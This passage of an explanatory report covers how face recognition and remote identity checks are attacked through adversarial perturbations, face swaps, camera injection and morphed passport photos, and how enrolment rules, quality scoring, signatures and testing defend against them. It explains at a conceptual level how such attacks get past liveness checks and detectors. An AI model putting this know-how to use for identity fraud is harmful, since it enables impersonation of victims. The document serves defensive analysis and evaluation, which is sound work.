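An attacker who expects compression can look for the change that causes the largest error after compression. The compressor cannot block all such changes, because it has to keep the coarse patterns that the recognition network uses, and a perturbation made of similar patterns also survives. Keeping the settings secret would help only a little, because published passport standards recommend compression ratios and an attacker can also choose a change that works across many settings.

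*FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to protect people. The tool alters a person's photograph before they post it online, so that a face swap made from it no longer matches them. It changes no pixel by more than 9 of the 256 brightness levels, and it calculates the changes to allow for random blurring, resizing and cropping. After two swapping programs had processed the protected photographs, commercial services matched the results to the person in the photograph between 0% and 17% of the time, compared with over 90% without protection. The tool did not use those services' networks to calculate its changes.

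The contest's perturbations were designed without knowledge of the winner's blur, so the blur probably worked better against them than it would against an attacker who knew about it. Tremoço and colleagues cite earlier research in which such defences often failed once attackers adapted. Compression and smoothing take little computation and may stop careless attacks, but a test with fixed perturbations cannot show that they make a system secure.

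### Face-swapped video in 2018

Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, tested whether recognition systems accept a swapped face as the person it imitates. From a collection of short videos of 43 people, they picked 16 pairs who looked alike, for example because they had similar hair or moustaches. They trained swapping networks for each pair and put each person's face into the other's videos, making 320 videos at each of two quality levels. They then enrolled each person from two real videos and set the threshold at the equal-error point for real videos:

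| | VGG | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, real videos | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Lower-quality swaps accepted | 88.75% | 94.38% |
| Higher-quality swaps accepted | 85.62% | 95.00% |

Choosing similar people probably made the swaps more convincing, since the hair and the outline of the head still belonged to the original person. But the resemblance alone was not enough to produce a match. Assuming everyone's real videos were compared with everyone else's enrolment, lookalikes made up about 3% of the non-mated comparisons. Even if all of VGG's false matches on real videos had involved lookalikes, it would have accepted only about 1% of the lookalike comparisons.

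Korshunov and Marcel needed about 400 video frames of each person and 12 hours of training on a powerful graphics processor to make their higher-quality swaps. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a single public photograph and a consumer graphics card are now enough to swap a face during a live video call.

### Why a good swap matches

A face swap must combine one person's identity with another person's pose, expression and lighting. Wang and colleagues explain that current programs extract the identity with an encoder, a network that turns a face into a list of features much as a recognition system makes a template. The program then generates a new picture meant to preserve those features. If they are preserved, the swapped face has nearly the same template as the imitated person's, and a system that compares templates will accept it, as it was designed to.

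In 2018 FaceNet was the more accurate of the two networks but accepted more swaps, so a more accurate recognition network does not solve the problem. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (2019) describes such a swap as effectively a morph of two people, although a swap, unlike a morph, has to match only one of them.

For their baseline, Wang and colleagues used two programs to put the faces of 100 people into photographs of ten others. They compared each swap with the photograph that had supplied the face. Depending on the program, Baidu's service matched 91.6% or 94.4% of the swaps with the imitated person, Tencent's 95.4% or 97.9%, and Face++ 99.3% or 99.9%. A different photograph of the same person would usually score lower, as with morphs. In a remote identity check, however, the attacker may have the same photograph as the system. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic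 Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) considers an attacker who has obtained the victim's identity document and makes the swap from its picture.

Another protective method, *ID-Eraser* (2026), lowered the average similarity of swapped faces from 84.0 to 53.9 on Baidu's service and from 76.5 to 35.6 on Tencent's. These averages do not show how many swaps would still pass.

The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) tested five ways of making fake faces against five recognition networks, using videos of 36 people. The small networks typical of phones were especially easy to fool, which does not fit a simple rule that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. Some of the methods animated the victim's own face instead of swapping it. In those cases the network identified the face correctly, although the video was fake.

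### Video that does not come from the camera

Unlike a border gate, a bank that opens accounts remotely has to rely on the applicant's phone or computer for the video. An attacker may be able to replace the camera's signal with a manipulated one, which is called an injection attack. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) explains that a liveness check, meant to establish that a real person is present, usually runs before face recognition.

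The 2025 paper on remote identity checks describes them as two tests that must both be passed. The face in the video must match the document, and the liveness software must find a live person. A real-time swap can pass both because it has the victim's features and follows the attacker's movements, and neither test establishes that the video came from a camera.

Good results from older liveness tests therefore do not apply to injected video. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports a US government test of 18 liveness systems, in which the best systems blocked every attack. The test used presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a printed photograph or a mask. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the government is now extending its tests to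 deepfakes.

Many services ask users to make a gesture, because an unusual pose or a hand in front of the face can disrupt a live swap. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested random gestures in 108 live sessions, both genuine and fake, with six people, 24 impersonated identities and two swapping programs. Gestures improved detection overall compared with sitting still, but their effect varied between attack set-ups. The fake sessions also took longer to satisfy the system, which could be a useful warning sign. However, a slow connection or a confused customer may also cause delays, and six people are too few to set a reliable time limit.

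Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, studied how a phone moves while someone takes a selfie, since an injected video might lack matching movement. Their best method distinguished users by movement with an equal error rate of 1.07%, but only on the same phone and in the same session. They have not yet tested it on real injection attacks, and an attacker who can replace the video may be able to replace the motion data too.

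European rules now require more direct tests. Companies that provide officially recognised trust services, such as electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules that cover injection attacks, according to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. One vendor's system has already blocked every attack in a laboratory evaluation, according to Burt (2026) in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*.

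A defence that scores perfectly in a small test can still have a noticeable failure rate, and the score covers only the attacks that the laboratory tried. To get closer to a worst-case figure, testers would need to know how the defence works and be able to change their attacks after each failure.

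## Protecting enrolment and checking images

A passport office that photographs every applicant itself has little need to look for morphs, because the applicant never handles the file. An office that accepts photographs from applicants has to find the manipulated ones among thousands of unaltered ones, and detectors still miss many manipulated photographs. In 2025 Germany and the US immigration service stopped accepting applicants' own photographs, but Britain and Australia still accept them.

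Different alterations can enter at each stage of a document photograph's life:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Blur, lens distortion, bad light; a mask or heavy make-up | A supervised camera with automatic checks |
| Submission | Retouching, stretching, morphs, face swaps; printing and scanning | The office takes the photograph, or gets it directly from the photographer |
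| Issue | Cropping, shrinking and compression | Morph detection before compression, then a digital signature |
| Storage | Replacement of the photograph; further compression | The signature, and a full-size copy in the office's register |
| Comparison | A poor or injected probe; ageing of the holder | A supervised camera, further attempts, an officer |

A manipulated image that is accepted at submission stays in the document, sometimes for ten years. No later safeguard removes it, though a differential morph detector at a border gate may still flag it.

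### Germany's rules of 2025

Since 1 May 2025, German offices have required digital photographs for passports, identity cards and residence permits. heise online's *Digital photos only* reports that offices could still accept paper photographs in exceptional cases until 31 July. According to BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security, applicants can either have their picture taken at the office, which is called live enrolment, or have a photographer send it through a certified cloud service. BSI says the law is meant to prevent image manipulation, particularly morphing.

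Most offices use PointID, a device from the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei. It records a one-second video of up to 30 images and selects the best, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. It also checks for presentation attacks such as masks. Staff must be able to see the device at all times, so many offices could not put it in the lobby or waiting room where they had space.

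A photographer uploads the picture in encrypted form and gives the applicant a printed code similar to a QR code. The office scans the code to fetch the picture, so the applicant never has a file to edit. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026), a government reply to questions from Green members of parliament, puts the share of photographs arriving through the cloud at about 40%. PointID supplies about 32%. If the two figures cover the same documents, the remaining 28% or so come mainly from other makers' devices.

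For two-fifths of the photographs, security therefore depends on the photographer. A dishonest photographer could upload a morph over a secure connection, and a well-meaning one might smooth the customer's skin out of habit. More than 3,200 photography businesses had registered by the time the rule took effect. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* also warns of untrustworthy providers and human error. The institute has an interest in saying this because it develops detection software, but the weakness is real. A clerk can compare the applicant with the uploaded picture, but people accept most morphs. If an office can investigate only a few alarms a day, it should run its morph detector on the photographers' pictures first.

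The option of using a photographer was a political compromise. According to DATABUND, a German industry association, the Interior Ministry proposed in 2019 that offices should supervise the taking of every photograph on their own premises. It softened the plan after protests from businesses, tradespeople and local authorities.

Even live enrolment proves only that the photograph shows the person who applied. If someone applies with a stolen birth certificate, the passport will contain a genuine photograph of the applicant under a false name.

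### Who pays, and for what benefit?

A PointID photograph costs the applicant €6, compared with €10 to €30 at most studios. The Green members objected that people can no longer avoid the cost by taking their own picture. They also said that some offices send children under six, or shorter than 1.20 metres, to a photographer. The government answered that the device is designed for people between 1.20 and 2.10 metres tall but can, with some help, photograph anyone. It added that Bundesdruckerei has improved the device for infants.

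DATABUND mainly objects that people who never use the devices have to pay for them. The original plan was to charge €6 per use. With 11.4 million documents a year, half of them involving the devices, that would have raised €34.2 million. Bundesdruckerei instead raised its price for every document by €4.90 in August 2025, which comes to about €55.9 million a year. DATABUND considers it obvious that this increase pays for PointID. The government's breakdown of the identity card fee includes €7.46 for infrastructure, including equipment for capturing biometric data, but no separate figure for PointID.

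If DATABUND is right, the cost is about 50 cents a year for a passport valid for ten years. That seems a reasonable price for closing the easiest route for morphs. The complaint about fairness remains, since photographers must compete with a device that local offices get free. The government argues in defence that many small towns have no photographer within reasonable distance.

The questioners also worried about photographs stored in the cloud. The government replied that certified services must encrypt the photographs all the way from the photographer to the passport office, fall under the law of an EU country, and delete each photograph after the office has fetched it, or within six months at the latest. An applicant can ask the office to have the photograph kept after it has been fetched, for up to six months from upload.

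The benefit is harder to establish. The German government has no count of morphs in its documents. Police recorded 87,969 cases of document forgery in 2025, but this category combines suspected photo manipulation with many other offences. Biometric Update reports that ten of 112 respondents to a survey at a NIST conference said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, though some of these may overlap. Without a figure from before May 2025, Germany will struggle to show that its rule has worked. The argument for the rule is that morphs easily fool both software and people.

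### Rules in other countries

The US immigration agency, USCIS, adopted a similar rule on 12 December 2025. It now uses only photographs taken by the agency or other authorised bodies and no more than three years old, according to its *New Photo Policy Helps Prevent Immigration Fraud Through Enhanced Identity Verification* (2025). It previously reused some photographs for up to ten years. The rule covers immigration documents, not US passports. Boston University expects many applicants to need an extra in-person appointment (*USCIS Will Stop Accepting Self-Submitted Photos*, 2025).

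Britain gives applicants much more freedom. According to its official page *Get a passport photo*, they can use a code from a photo booth or shop, or take a picture with their own device while they apply online. The picture must be "unaltered by computer software", but someone planning fraud will ignore that rule. Australia requires a print on heavy, glossy paper, according to the Australian Passport Office's *Understanding passport photo guidelines* (2026). Software and staff review every photograph, but printing and scanning can hide the traces that a morph detector needs.

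EU law does not require live enrolment for identity cards. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) says only that member states "could consider" it. EU citizens can cross borders within the Union with any member state's card, so a criminal can avoid the German rules by obtaining one from another member state. German passports issued with paper photographs just before the change will also stay valid until 2035.

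### What the quality software measures

An office that takes its own photographs still has to make sure they are usable. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5, published in April 2025, specifies how software should assess this. Its free reference implementation is OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), which BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* describes as suitable for uses such as border control.

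OFIQ gives each photograph a unified quality score from 0 to 100, where a higher score predicts better recognition. UNICEF's *python-ofiq*, a package for using OFIQ, lists more than 25 further measures. They cover both the picture, such as sharpness, even lighting, a uniform background and compression artifacts, and the person, such as the angle of the head, open eyes, a closed mouth and a neutral expression. Unlike the unified score, these separate measures show what to correct when the photograph is taken, such as closed eyes.

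One way to measure underexposure shows how such a check can work. Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, proposed the entropy of the face region:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. If all 256 brightness levels were equally common, H would be 8 bits. Grother's examples range from 2.4 bits for a very dark face to 7.1 bits. These values are equivalent to about 5 and 137 equally common levels, so the dark picture has almost no shading left from which to recognise the person.

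ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard. It covers photographs for identity documents, enrolment in other systems, and probes for immediate recognition.

### Reading an error-versus-discard curve

An error-versus-discard curve shows whether a quality score predicts recognition errors. The tester fixes the threshold, runs mated comparisons and discards them a few at a time, starting with those whose photographs have the lowest quality scores. The curve plots the false non-match rate (FNMR) of the remaining comparisons against the share discarded.

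In an invented example, 10,000 people each have one enrolled photograph and one probe, and the system wrongly rejects 100 of them:

| Share discarded | FNMR, useless score | FNMR, useful score | FNMR, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.71% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.42% | 0% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.25% | 0% |

Discarding photographs by a useless score removes good and bad ones alike, so the curve stays flat on average. With a perfect score, the first 100 discards would remove all 100 errors. For the useful score, a steep fall at the left-hand end, where few photographs are discarded, matters most, because no passport office can turn away a fifth of its applicants. Grother recommends looking only at low discard rates, for example below 5%.

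Discarding 5% in this example prevents 60 false rejections, but 440 people have to provide a new photograph when the old one would have worked. This takes a few seconds at a kiosk but may take weeks for someone who applied by post.

A score for a single photograph cannot predict every error, because the result also depends on the photograph it is compared with. Two pictures with the head turned 30 and 35 degrees to the same side may match well, although both are poor passport photographs. Grother still advises testers not to combine the two pictures' scores, because a passport office has only one picture when it decides whether to accept it.

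### A good score for a manipulated face

The curve uses only mated comparisons because most false matches come from two people looking alike, which can happen even with excellent photographs. Testers therefore cannot simply judge a quality score by how well it predicts false matches.

A high quality score means that a photograph should match its owner, which a well-made morph does. If the morph is sharp and evenly lit, with open eyes and a neutral expression, it may score well on every quality measure. Merkle and colleagues, whose survey laid the groundwork for OFIQ, treat detecting morphs and masks as a separate task from quality assessment.

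Retouching can even raise an image's quality score, for example by brightening one side of a face to make the lighting more uniform or by replacing a patterned wall in the background. The Australian Passport Office warns that such small edits can affect biometric checks. If an office rejects a photo because of a shadow and doesn't make it easy to retake, honest applicants have a reason to remove the shadow with an app.

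Quality checks help a little against deception by rejecting very blurred or tiny pictures, in which the software can mistake one person for another and a morph detector finds few traces of morphing. But an office should never treat a good quality score as evidence that a photograph is genuine.

### What a digital signature proves

To sign a photograph, the issuing authority computes the file's hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and uses a secret key to produce a signature for that hash. A gate recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody can make a valid signature for the new hash without the secret key.

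A valid signature proves that someone with the authority's key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It protects well against a criminal who replaces the photograph in a stolen passport. It does not show that the photograph was unaltered before signing, so a morph that the office accepts also gets a valid signature.

Similarly, the secure connection from a German photographer to the office prevents changes to the picture in transit but cannot detect changes the photographer made before uploading it.

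A digital signature does not prove that a document is the original. A photocopied QR code contains the same data and valid signature, so the face comparison has to stop anyone else from using it. If the code contains a morphed face, the comparison does not stop either of the two people whose faces were combined. They would have to share a morphed passport, but each could carry a printed copy of the code.

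### Why small files need earlier checks

The authority has to sign the final file, because compressing a photograph after signing would change its hash. The safe order is to take the photograph, check it for manipulation, shrink and compress it, and then sign it.

This order matters most for the compact images in barcodes, which are still accurate enough for recognition at about a kilobyte. Grother warned in May 2025 that the image must be trusted because attack detection is impossible after compression. In one example from his slides, a photograph of 1,205 × 1,326 pixels was reduced to a WebP image of 64 × 70. Each remaining pixel replaces about 357 original ones, so a double edge a few pixels wide along an eyelid disappears, but the coarse features that identify the person survive. In a morph, the coarse features of both people should survive too, so the attack could still work after compression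 has removed the evidence of it.

"Impossible" may be too strong for differential detectors, which depend less on fine traces. But nobody seems to have published a test of them on images of this size, so issuers should not rely on them. According to Biometric Update, Jakub Sochor of the vendor Innovatrics also calls detection on such images unreliable and recommends checking for morphs and presentation attacks at enrolment.

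The planned standard for compact faces, ISO/IEC 59794-5, was still in development in 2026. It would be more useful if the signed data included a field for how the authority obtained the photograph. One byte could distinguish between live enrolment, a photographer's upload and a picture supplied by the applicant, so a verifier could treat applicant-supplied pictures with more caution.

The UN refugee agency plans to print faces on credentials. Funding cuts in 2025 left it with fewer staff to register people, and it wants to do more online. If refugees send in their own pictures for the printed codes, the agency will have to detect manipulation when they submit them, in photos of whatever quality their phones produce. Using its remaining staff to photograph people in person would be safer than relying on later checks.

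If an office keeps the full-size photograph, an investigator can go back to it later. German offices keep it at least until they issue a new document, and at most until five years after the old one expires. DATABUND questions a draft rule that would require offices to send other authorities the photograph at its original size. It fears long transfer times when German states build central photo registers, and says that smaller, compressed copies have been sufficient in practice. Those copies may be good enough for recognising somebody, but an investigator who suspects a morph needs the original. Offices could meet both needs by sending small copies by default and the original on request.

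### What a robustness test should report

An agency that buys recognition software needs to know how well it works on altered photographs. A test should report both the false match rate (FMR) and the FNMR at the threshold the operator will use, counting every failure to make a template as a rejection. Results with a reset threshold are a useful addition but can mislead on their own, as they did when JPEG AI images produced five errors and the originals 32. For manipulated pictures, the test should also report how many match the person they imitate.

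The report should say whether the enrolled image, the probe or both were altered, because false matches are a greater risk when both are.

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 genuine photographs may therefore still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the rate at which NIST now ranks morph detectors. The photographs should show 1,000 different people, because a detector tends to get pictures of the same person all right or all wrong. If a detector catches 82% of 323 morphs, its detection rate also has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

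For deliberate manipulation, the tester should use tools that the developer did not have for training, and attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Here is how three NIST evaluations compare:

| Evaluation | Threshold | Error rates | Altered image | Size | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, 2011 | Both held and reset | FMR and FNMR | Enrolled | Thousands of photographs | Not applicable |
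| Compact images, 2025 | Held when measuring FMR | Both, but at different thresholds | Enrolled | 1.25 million mated and 93 million non-mated comparisons | Not applicable |
| Morph detection, ongoing | Set by the false alarm rate | Missed morphs and false alarms | Enrolled | 323 morphs in the high-quality handmade set | Largely |

Among tests of accidental alterations, the 2025 trial of compact images comes closest to meeting these requirements, although it lacks results by sex, race and age. The morph evaluation is the best official test of deliberate alterations. Ngan and colleagues designed it in tiers, from morphs made with simple apps to those made with commercial-grade tools, and NIST runs the developers' software on its own image collections. A test limited to familiar tools would not have shown that single-image detectors have trouble with new kinds of morph.

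But NIST sets each detector's threshold using the genuine photographs in the test. A passport office has to choose its threshold beforehand, and its own photographs may produce more false alarms. None of the three evaluations tests the recognition software, the morph detector and the officer together. An agency could do so by issuing morphed test passports to its staff and having them go through its gates unannounced.
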